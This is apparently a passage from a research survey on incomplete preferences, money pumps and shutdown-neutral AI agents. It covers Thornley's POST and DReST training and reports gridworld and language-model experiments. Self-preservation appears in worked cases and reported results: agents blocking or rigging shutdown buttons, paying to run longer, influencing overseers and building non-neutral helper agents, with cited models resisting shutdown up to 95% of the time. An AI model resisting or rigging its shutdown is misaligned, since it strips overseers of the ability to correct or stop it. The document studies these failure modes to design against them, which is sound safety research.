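| First choice | Second choice | Total | Weight on power that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A− | (5,2) | 2/3 or more |
| A | B | (4,4) | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| B | B | (2,6) | 1/2 or less |
| B | A− | (3,4) | none, since (4,4) dominates it |

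An operator who starts with A can still take either option on the second day. One who starts with B has to take B again, although they could have taken A− if the second menu had been the only one. Each choice narrows the range of weights that later choices can fit, which is the lazy completion Wentworth described. A long and varied series of choices could narrow that range to almost nothing.

The constraint can be severe. In the two-step tree, suppose the second state offers (1, 1.1) instead of B. The operator may turn down A to get it, since neither dominates the other. The operator must then choose (1, 1.1) over A− = (2, 1), giving up one unit of power for a tenth of a unit of irrigation. An operator with fixed weights would make these choices only if power had less than 5% of the weight.

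Petersen can reply that before the first choice, three plans were permissible and the operator could have carried out any of them. No single complete ranking would have predicted this, since each plan requires a different range of weights, apart from ties at the boundaries. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* supports separating preference from permission in this way. In Bradley's puzzle, a person faces a series of choices between a diving holiday and a safari that they can't compare. The solution allows incomplete preferences to be rational over time, but requires a subtler link between what a person prefers and what they may rationally choose. On this view, an operator who has to take B need not prefer it.

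Both sides are therefore partly right, because DSM leaves the operator's initial options open, but earlier choices can still determine later ones. How much they determine depends on whether a gain on one day can make up for a loss on another. If each day's water and power went to different customers, and the operator compared plans day by day, choosing B and then A− would be nondominated, and the first day's choice would not restrict the second. Some weights would still fit each plan, but they could differ from day to day, so they would be little help in predicting the next choice.

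### Bounds on trammelling when new options appear

Petersen concedes that trammelling can occur when the agent discovers options it hadn't considered. For example, an operator who has chosen B over A must refuse a later, unexpected offer of A−. Petersen proves that if the discovery only rearranges options that were already available, choices that were open remain open. If the discovery adds new options, the proof limits how much trammelling can occur.

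To state the limit, Petersen sorts all possible outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. Suppose each outcome has a colour and a price, and the agent compares prices only within a colour. Then the choice among the best outcomes of each colour stays open however many new options appear, and each colour has at least one such outcome.

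This limit doesn't carry over to Pareto dominance, because vectors can't be sorted into such classes. The agent can compare A− = (2,1) with (2,3), and (2,3) with B = (1,3), but it can't compare A− with B. A weaker result does hold. The choice among a set of incomparable outcomes stays open if no outcome the agent could ever consider dominates any of them. If A, A− and B were the only possible outcomes, the choice between A and B would never close. But if the agent can always imagine a dam that yields more power and more irrigation, no outcome meets the condition, so the result doesn't apply.

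Wentworth later restated the question in terms of revealed preferences, which an observer would infer from what the agent does and which can differ from the preferences in its decision rule. Petersen replied that there will always be relevant options between which DSM doesn't force a choice, and that the agent won't try to make one of them more likely than another. Wentworth remained unsure and asked for a worked case with uncertain opportunities to trade and a chance to precommit. The two-menu example suggests that the answer will depend on which options DSM doesn't force a choice between.

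### When the principals disagree about the facts

Wentworth and Lorell assumed that the committee's members share the same beliefs, and noted that members who don't might bet with each other. Critch works out what such bets do to the weights. Two people, each with a utility function and beliefs about the world, build a machine to act for both. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal for them, each judging by their own beliefs, exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that after every history h the machine maximises

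w₁ · P₁(h) · E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂ · P₂(h) · E₂[U₂ | h]

Here P₁(h) is the probability that the first person's beliefs assigned to the machine's observations so far, given its actions, and E₁[U₁ | h] is that person's expected utility from now on, according to their own beliefs. The machine therefore gives more weight to the person whose beliefs better predicted its observations.

In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from sharing it equally.

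With equal starting weights, a red cake shifts the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, while sharing it scores 20. A robot with fixed weights would share the cake if Alice's weight was between 1/3 and 2/3, and would otherwise give it all to the same person whatever its colour. Critch shows that any such robot, however it breaks ties, is worse than the bet for at least one of them. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁(h) and P₂(h) are always equal and the weights stay constant.

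The starting weights and the two sets of beliefs determine every shift in these weights in advance, unlike when an operator improvises a new trade-off at each step. But the policy is optimal only by each person's own beliefs. An observer who thinks red and green are equally likely would expect each person to get 15 on average, which is worse for both than sharing.

Critch's machine still maximises expected utility in a more artificial sense. The proof uses an imaginary hidden coin, weighted by w₁ and w₂, that decides both whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. The machine's policy is optimal for that imaginary problem. So a machine that never maximises a fixed sum of its principals' utilities can fit the formal definition of an expected utility maximiser, if an observer may choose a utility function and beliefs that make its policy optimal.

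### Which kind of utility maximiser

The geometry shows that weights exist for a nondominated plan if the designer permits randomisation and the user cares about averages. One set of weights fits a whole lifetime of choices if the agent also plans them as a single problem in which only the totals matter, and if its principals share the same beliefs. Someone who observed such an agent's whole life could not distinguish its behaviour from that of a utility maximiser.

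That doesn't show that the agent had a complete ranking before it committed, or that committing gave it one it would use in other problems. Two copies of the same operator could face the same tree, and one could commit to A and the other to B. An observer who knew only their preferences could predict that neither would take A−, but not whether each would take A or B.

If the copies planned separately, they could repeat the mistake from Monday and Tuesday, with one choosing B over A and the other choosing (3,1) over (2,3). Each copy's plan would be nondominated and optimal under some set of weights, but their combined total would be dominated. To avoid this, the copies would have to commit together or adopt the same weights.

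## What this means for agents designed to be neutral about shutdown

An AI agent that can achieve more by running longer has a reason to stop its operators from shutting it down. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between histories of different length, so that they have no reason to give anything up to hasten or prevent shutdown. Such an agent has preferential gaps by design, so money pumps become a practical concern.

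Critics of this design say that the agent wastes resources, that training or self-modification would remove the gaps in its preferences, and that a commitment strong enough to protect it from money pumps would also make it resist shutdown.

### Preferences only within each length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

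- The agent has a preference between many pairs of histories of the same length.
- It lacks a preference between every pair of histories of different length.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

Suppose an agent collects coins and can end up with a short history and 3 coins, a short history and 2 coins, or a long history and 5 coins. Under POST it prefers 3 coins to 2 in the short histories, but has no preference between the long history and either short one. The three options have the same structure as A, A− and B. The gap in the agent's preferences is wider than with Pareto dominance, because no number of coins would make it prefer one length to the other. If the long history had 500 coins, the agent would still pick at random between it and a short history with 3.

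An agent that was merely indifferent between the short history with 3 coins and the long one with 5 wouldn't stay neutral about shutdown. Adding a coin to the long history would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and adding one to the short history would give it a reason to seek shutdown.

### Why the agent wouldn't pay to keep running

Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between histories of known length, because whatever it does, it gives every length some probability. Resisting and allowing shutdown are then two lotteries over the same lengths, with different odds. This is a reply to the objection that an agent that picks at random between short and long histories might resist shutdown half the time.

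For such lotteries, Thornley derives a condition called Neutrality, which requires the agent to choose one lottery over another if it likes the first at least as much given each possible shutdown time, and more given at least one. This is Pareto dominance applied to how well the agent does on average given each shutdown time. Thornley earlier called a similar condition Timestep Dominance. The original proposal used a variant, Timestep Near-Dominance, which Petersen summarised as requiring, roughly, that the agent not mind shifting probability between shutdown times.

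Thornley's example is a misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip.

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, since (1,3) dominates (0,2).

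The derivation starts by extending POST to lotteries, using three further conditions. One of these is Negative Dominance, the axiom Lederman showed is in tension with Independence. The derivation then adds the principle that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. Thornley gives the example of a customer whose free ice cream flavour is decided by the spin of a wheel. If the customer has no preference among the flavours, they won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.

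Neutrality prevents resistance only if resisting makes the agent worse off given some length and no better off given any other. Thornley expects this to be true almost always, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could spend on its goals. But the agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. One critic has pointed out that an agent may also have idle capacity, or may need fewer resources to send its operators false data than to gather true data. In such cases, neutrality gives the agent no reason to avoid tampering.

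Surviving after resisting could also be evidence that the agent is powerful. If it then expected to make 10 paperclips, resisting would give (0,10), which (1,3) doesn't dominate. Thornley answers that surviving after only token resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer token resistance, which hardly changes its chance of survival.

Neutrality also leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. If we list the payoff with early shutdown first and the payoff without it second, the options are (1,1) and (0,3), and neither dominates the other. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utilities given each possible trajectory length and picks the option with the higher sum, ignoring how likely each length is. Here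 it picks the second option, because 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1. The designer can train the agent to give some lengths more weight than others.

### The money pump with coins

In the coin version of the two-step tree, the agent can take the short history with 3 coins or move on. If it moves on, it chooses between the short history with 2 coins and the long one with 5. Stepwise choice permits it to move on and then take 2 coins, although it could have had 3 coins in a history of the same length.

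Resolute choice and Dynamic Strong Maximality both rule out the plan that ends with 2 coins and allow the other two plans. Thornley relies on resolute choice and sets aside the dispute about whether it is rational, since a designer only needs an agent that *can* make a plan and keep to it.

Neutrality+ removes this pump in another way. Agents that satisfy it rank all lotteries over the same finite set of lengths, so Thornley describes their preferences as complete in deployment. Suppose the agent can't be sure when shutdown will come. Taking the 3 nearby coins gives (3,3), taking only 2 gives (2,2), and heading for the 5 distant coins gives (0,5) because an early shutdown would interrupt the trip. The sums are 6, 4 and 5, so an agent with this ranking takes the 3 coins at once. If it had passed up the 3, it would head for the 5 rather than take the 2. A complete ranking doesn't always prevent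 dominated policies when outcomes depend on chance, as the example of the dam operator who judged policies by the lower of two averages shows.

### Whether a committed agent would resist

John Wentworth objected that a committed agent acts as if its preferences were complete. He argued that the agent will therefore stop its operators from pressing the shutdown button if its plan leads to a history in which nobody presses it, which defeats the purpose of the design.

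Petersen agreed that leaving both histories open at the start isn't enough to make an agent shutdownable, and pointed to the further conditions in Thornley's proposal. Thornley then argued that those conditions still hold after the agent commits to a course of action. Repeated choice may turn a gap in the agent's preferences into something like a preference, but it doesn't reverse a preference the agent already has, and a neutral agent already prefers to leave the shutdown button alone.

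Suppose the agent has set out for the long history with 5 coins. If it leaves the button alone, operators press it half the time, and the agent ends with 2 coins after an early shutdown or 5 after a late one. Blocking the button cuts the chance of a press to one in ten but costs a coin, so the agent ends with 1 coin or 4. Blocking raises the average from 3.5 coins to 3.7, but leaving the button alone gives one more coin whether shutdown is early or late. Leaving it alone therefore dominates blocking, and a neutral agent does so. An agent committed to ending up with the long history would block the button. The agent therefore has to commit to a course of action and leave the length of the history to chance.

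Thornley added that a gap between two histories closes only if the agent has to choose between them directly. To face that choice, the agent would have to be certain of their lengths and later become uncertain again, which never happens if it updates its beliefs on evidence in the standard way. Thornley was less sure about the choice between 2 coins and the long history, where a committed agent reliably picks the long history. That agent may or may not also be willing to pay to make the long history more likely.

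Wentworth's other argument, which is harder to answer, treats the agent as a committee with one member for each shutdown time. The members could agree at the start to have the button pressed in situations where early shutdown is worth most and kept unpressed where late shutdown is worth most. Petersen replied that an agent with incomplete preferences needn't be a committee, although collusion would be a major problem for anyone who built one that way.

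The trade can also arise without a committee. Suppose a neutral agent will face one of two situations with equal probability, and operators press the button early half the time in each. In the *near* situation, the agent gets 8 coins whether shutdown is early or late. In the *far* situation, it gets 1 coin if shutdown is early and 12 if it is late. The agent can spend one coin to rig the button, which raises the chance of an early press to 90% in the near situation or lowers it to 10% in the far one.

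| Situation | Action | Average coins if shutdown is early | Average coins if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | leave the button | 8 | 8 |
| Near | rig it | 7 | 7 |
| Far | leave the button | 1 | 12 |
| Far | rig it | 0 | 11 |
| Both, seen from the start | leave both buttons | 4.5 | 10 |
| Both, seen from the start | rig both buttons | 6.3 | 10.6 |

Whatever the length, leaving the button alone is better by one coin within each situation, but rigging both buttons is better from the start. Rigging both keeps the overall chance of early shutdown at one-half, but nine-tenths of early shutdowns then happen in the near situation, so the average number of coins given early shutdown is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.3.

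The one-way principle fails here because it relied on each branch having a fixed probability. An average *given* early shutdown depends on which branches the early shutdowns come from, and the agent can change that. Petersen's consistency results under uncertainty don't apply either, because they assume that a plan's value is the probability-weighted average of its branches' values. Thornley's reply about gaps doesn't help, because no gap has closed. Neutrality itself ranks the rigging plan higher, and so does Neutrality+, whatever positive weights the designer gives the two lengths.

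A resolute agent that applied neutrality to whole plans would therefore rig both buttons. An agent that applied neutrality afresh at each choice, and used its plan only to settle choices that neutrality leaves open, would rig neither button and would also avoid the money pump with coins. But if this second agent could set up a program in advance to rig whichever button it meets, at the same cost, neutrality would favour doing so, because setting up the program would itself be a current choice.

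Thornley recommends discouraging resistance to shutdown, for example by training agents to dislike it or threatening to stop cooperating with agents that try it. In this example, rigging the buttons would have to cost the agent more than 2.8 coins before leaving them alone was better for both trajectory lengths. We don't know how often real agents would have such opportunities.

### Training an agent to pick lengths at random

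Ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce preferential gaps. If the agent can see the full state, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and an agent that follows one always picks the same trajectory length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) uses a different reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

The agent repeats the same task many times without being able to observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

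r = λ^( a − (i − 1)/k ) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a history of the current length.

Dividing the number of coins by m gives 1 for 3 coins in a short history or 5 in a long one, but only ⅔ for 2 coins in a short history. The result is then multiplied by a discount factor that penalises repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long history in the first run gets a factor of about 0.95 for choosing it again in the second, and about 1.05 for switching. Over 32 runs, always taking the long history with 5 coins earns about 15.9, while tossing a fair coin between that history and the short one with 3 coins earns about 32.7 on average. Alternating would earn slightly more, but the agent can't do that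 without remembering its last choice.

Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises two measures. The first, *neutrality*, is the entropy of the agent's distribution over lengths, which is 0 if it always picks the same length and 1 if it picks two lengths equally often. The second, *usefulness*, is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

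### Experiments in gridworlds

The simple agents in the 2024 experiments stored a separate entry for each state and were trained in a single gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether neural networks could learn the same behaviour and apply it in new grids. Each grid was at most five squares wide and contained coins, walls and a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers trained agents on 976 grids for 100 million steps, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and then tested them on 200 new grids. For comparison, they also trained default agents that simply earned the value of each coin. The results are averages over five training runs.

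| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were also more useful in the new grids, although the default agents did better in the grids they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random keeps the agents from overfitting. The neutrality scores are well below what an even split would give. An agent that chose one of two lengths 79% of the time in every grid would score about 0.74.

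These tests measure exploitability only indirectly. Usefulness compares what the agent collected with the most it could have collected from the *start* in a history of that length, so an agent that passes up 3 coins and ends a short history with 2 loses some of its score. This means DReST discourages the mistake in grids where it can occur. The network's input also includes the initial grid, which gives it some information about what the agent has passed up. But an agent that chose between its options with equal probability at both steps of the money pump with coins would still score 0.92 on usefulness and 0.81 on neutrality. An agent can thus choose stepwise and still get high average scores. A direct test would offer agents a sequence of trades and count how often they ended up with a dominated history.

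### Experiments with language models

A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports fine-tuning two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered four options: the best and worst short histories and the best and worst long ones. After training, both models split their choices almost evenly between the best short and best long histories on 500 new prompts about kinds of task they hadn't seen.

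Another 500 prompts tested neutrality when shutdown times were uncertain. The models could leave the odds of shutdown alone or accept a lower score at every history length to make longer histories more likely. As in the paperclip example, this second option always had the higher expected score. The models had trained only on choices without chance, so these prompts tested whether POST carries over to lotteries.

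| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of a long history | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest option | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

DReST training roughly halved the probability that agents would give something up to influence shutdown, and doing so was almost never their most likely choice after training. This is evidence that POST carries over to lotteries, but Neutrality requires that the agent *never* make this trade. If an agent samples its choices from these probabilities and makes the trade 30% of the time, it has about a 97% chance of making it at least once in ten independent opportunities. Always taking the most likely option would solve this, but the agent would no longer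 choose trajectory lengths at random.

Control prompts tested whether the models had merely learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown. Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown when doing so improved its score given each run length, as Neutrality requires. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even in those cases. In an earlier test, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, could influence a human overseer to run longer. A default version did so on 91% of 100 prompts, and a DReST version did so on 47%.

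Each prompt in the language-model tests presents a single choice, so the tests don't show whether a model would make a series of trades that leads to a dominated history. They also don't test the plan to rig both buttons, which benefits the agent only if it coordinates its choices across situations.

### Whether the gaps would last

If an agent keeps to a plan, money pumps no longer give it an incentive to complete its preferences. But the example with two buttons suggests another reason for it to modify itself. Before a neutral agent knows which situation it will face, it prefers to become one that rigs buttons. It would change how it acts later to satisfy the preferences it has now.

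An agent could also build other agents that aren't neutral. POST alone doesn't rule this out, according to one reply in a discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, because the agent would build them if they helped enough given each trajectory length. Thornley thinks the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and exact copies would also be neutral. Building a capable agent with different preferences would probably require a training process, which operators could watch for. A neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide that process merely to avoid an early shutdown.

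Further training by the developers may be a bigger risk. The default agents in the gridworlds had a neutrality of zero, so ordinary rewards clearly favour picking one length. Cullen and colleagues tested their agents at the end of DReST training, so their results don't show how quickly later training with ordinary rewards would remove the gaps. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than full alignment with human wishes, because POST is a simple condition and developers can observe the length of a history directly. Cullen and colleagues say they still have to test this hypothesis.

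### What neutrality costs

An agent that avoids the money pump doesn't waste coins by its own standards, but it can still waste them by its user's. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this a "safety tax". If the user wants only coins, an agent that always takes the long history delivers 5, while one that chooses between the best short and long histories with equal probability averages 4. If the long history instead yields 1,000 coins, the neutral agent averages 501.5. Thorstad points out that the number of coins lost has no upper limit, although with two lengths and an even split it is never more than half of what the user could have had.

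Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that not paying their taxes will leave them richer whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley accepts that it is a mistake for people, who prefer being free and poorer to being jailed and richer. An agent that satisfies POST has no such preference between short and long histories, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences.

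That reply defends the agent's rationality, but the user still loses coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness isn't the ordinary one, and say they chose it because an agent that maximised coins would have to prefer longer histories and might then resist shutdown. Thornley's better answer is that deployed agents will face lotteries, where Neutrality+ lets them invest for the long term instead of picking history lengths at random. This reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, because the agent still won't give up a coin to make a valuable long history more likely. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how well such agents perform by the ordinary standard.

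Whether the tax is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown dangerously. Thorstad considers the evidence for such resistance weak. In one study of thirteen models, the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted 88% to 95% of the time when shutdown interrupted a task. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2%, 0% and 72%, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad also argues that an agent that cares about people's wishes will infer from a shutdown request that continuing may be harmful. But Thornley intends POST as a backstop for agents that *don't* care about those wishes, and the way today's models respond to clear instructions is limited evidence about such agents.

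### Giving shutdown strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that AI safety requires incomplete preferences, but they mean the human's. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, without letting those people say that two answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues show that a system that mistakes the resulting inconsistent choices for irrationality may have less reason to leave decisions to the human.

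For shutdown itself, they propose strict priority instead of a gap. If the human says "shut down", the agent ranks complying above evading, however much better it could do at its task by continuing. This agent doesn't need to be neutral about the length of its history. It could prefer 5 coins in a long history to 3 in a short one until the instruction came, so it would avoid the loss that Thorstad describes.

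Strict priority has its own difficulties. Benavoli and colleagues note that such a preference is hard to learn from data, because whether the human prefers shutdown depends on the instruction given. Strict priority also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain, because if complying always comes first, any reduction in the risk of failing to comply, however small, is worth any number of coins. An agent that followed this rule literally could spend all its resources on making its shutdown mechanism slightly more reliable.
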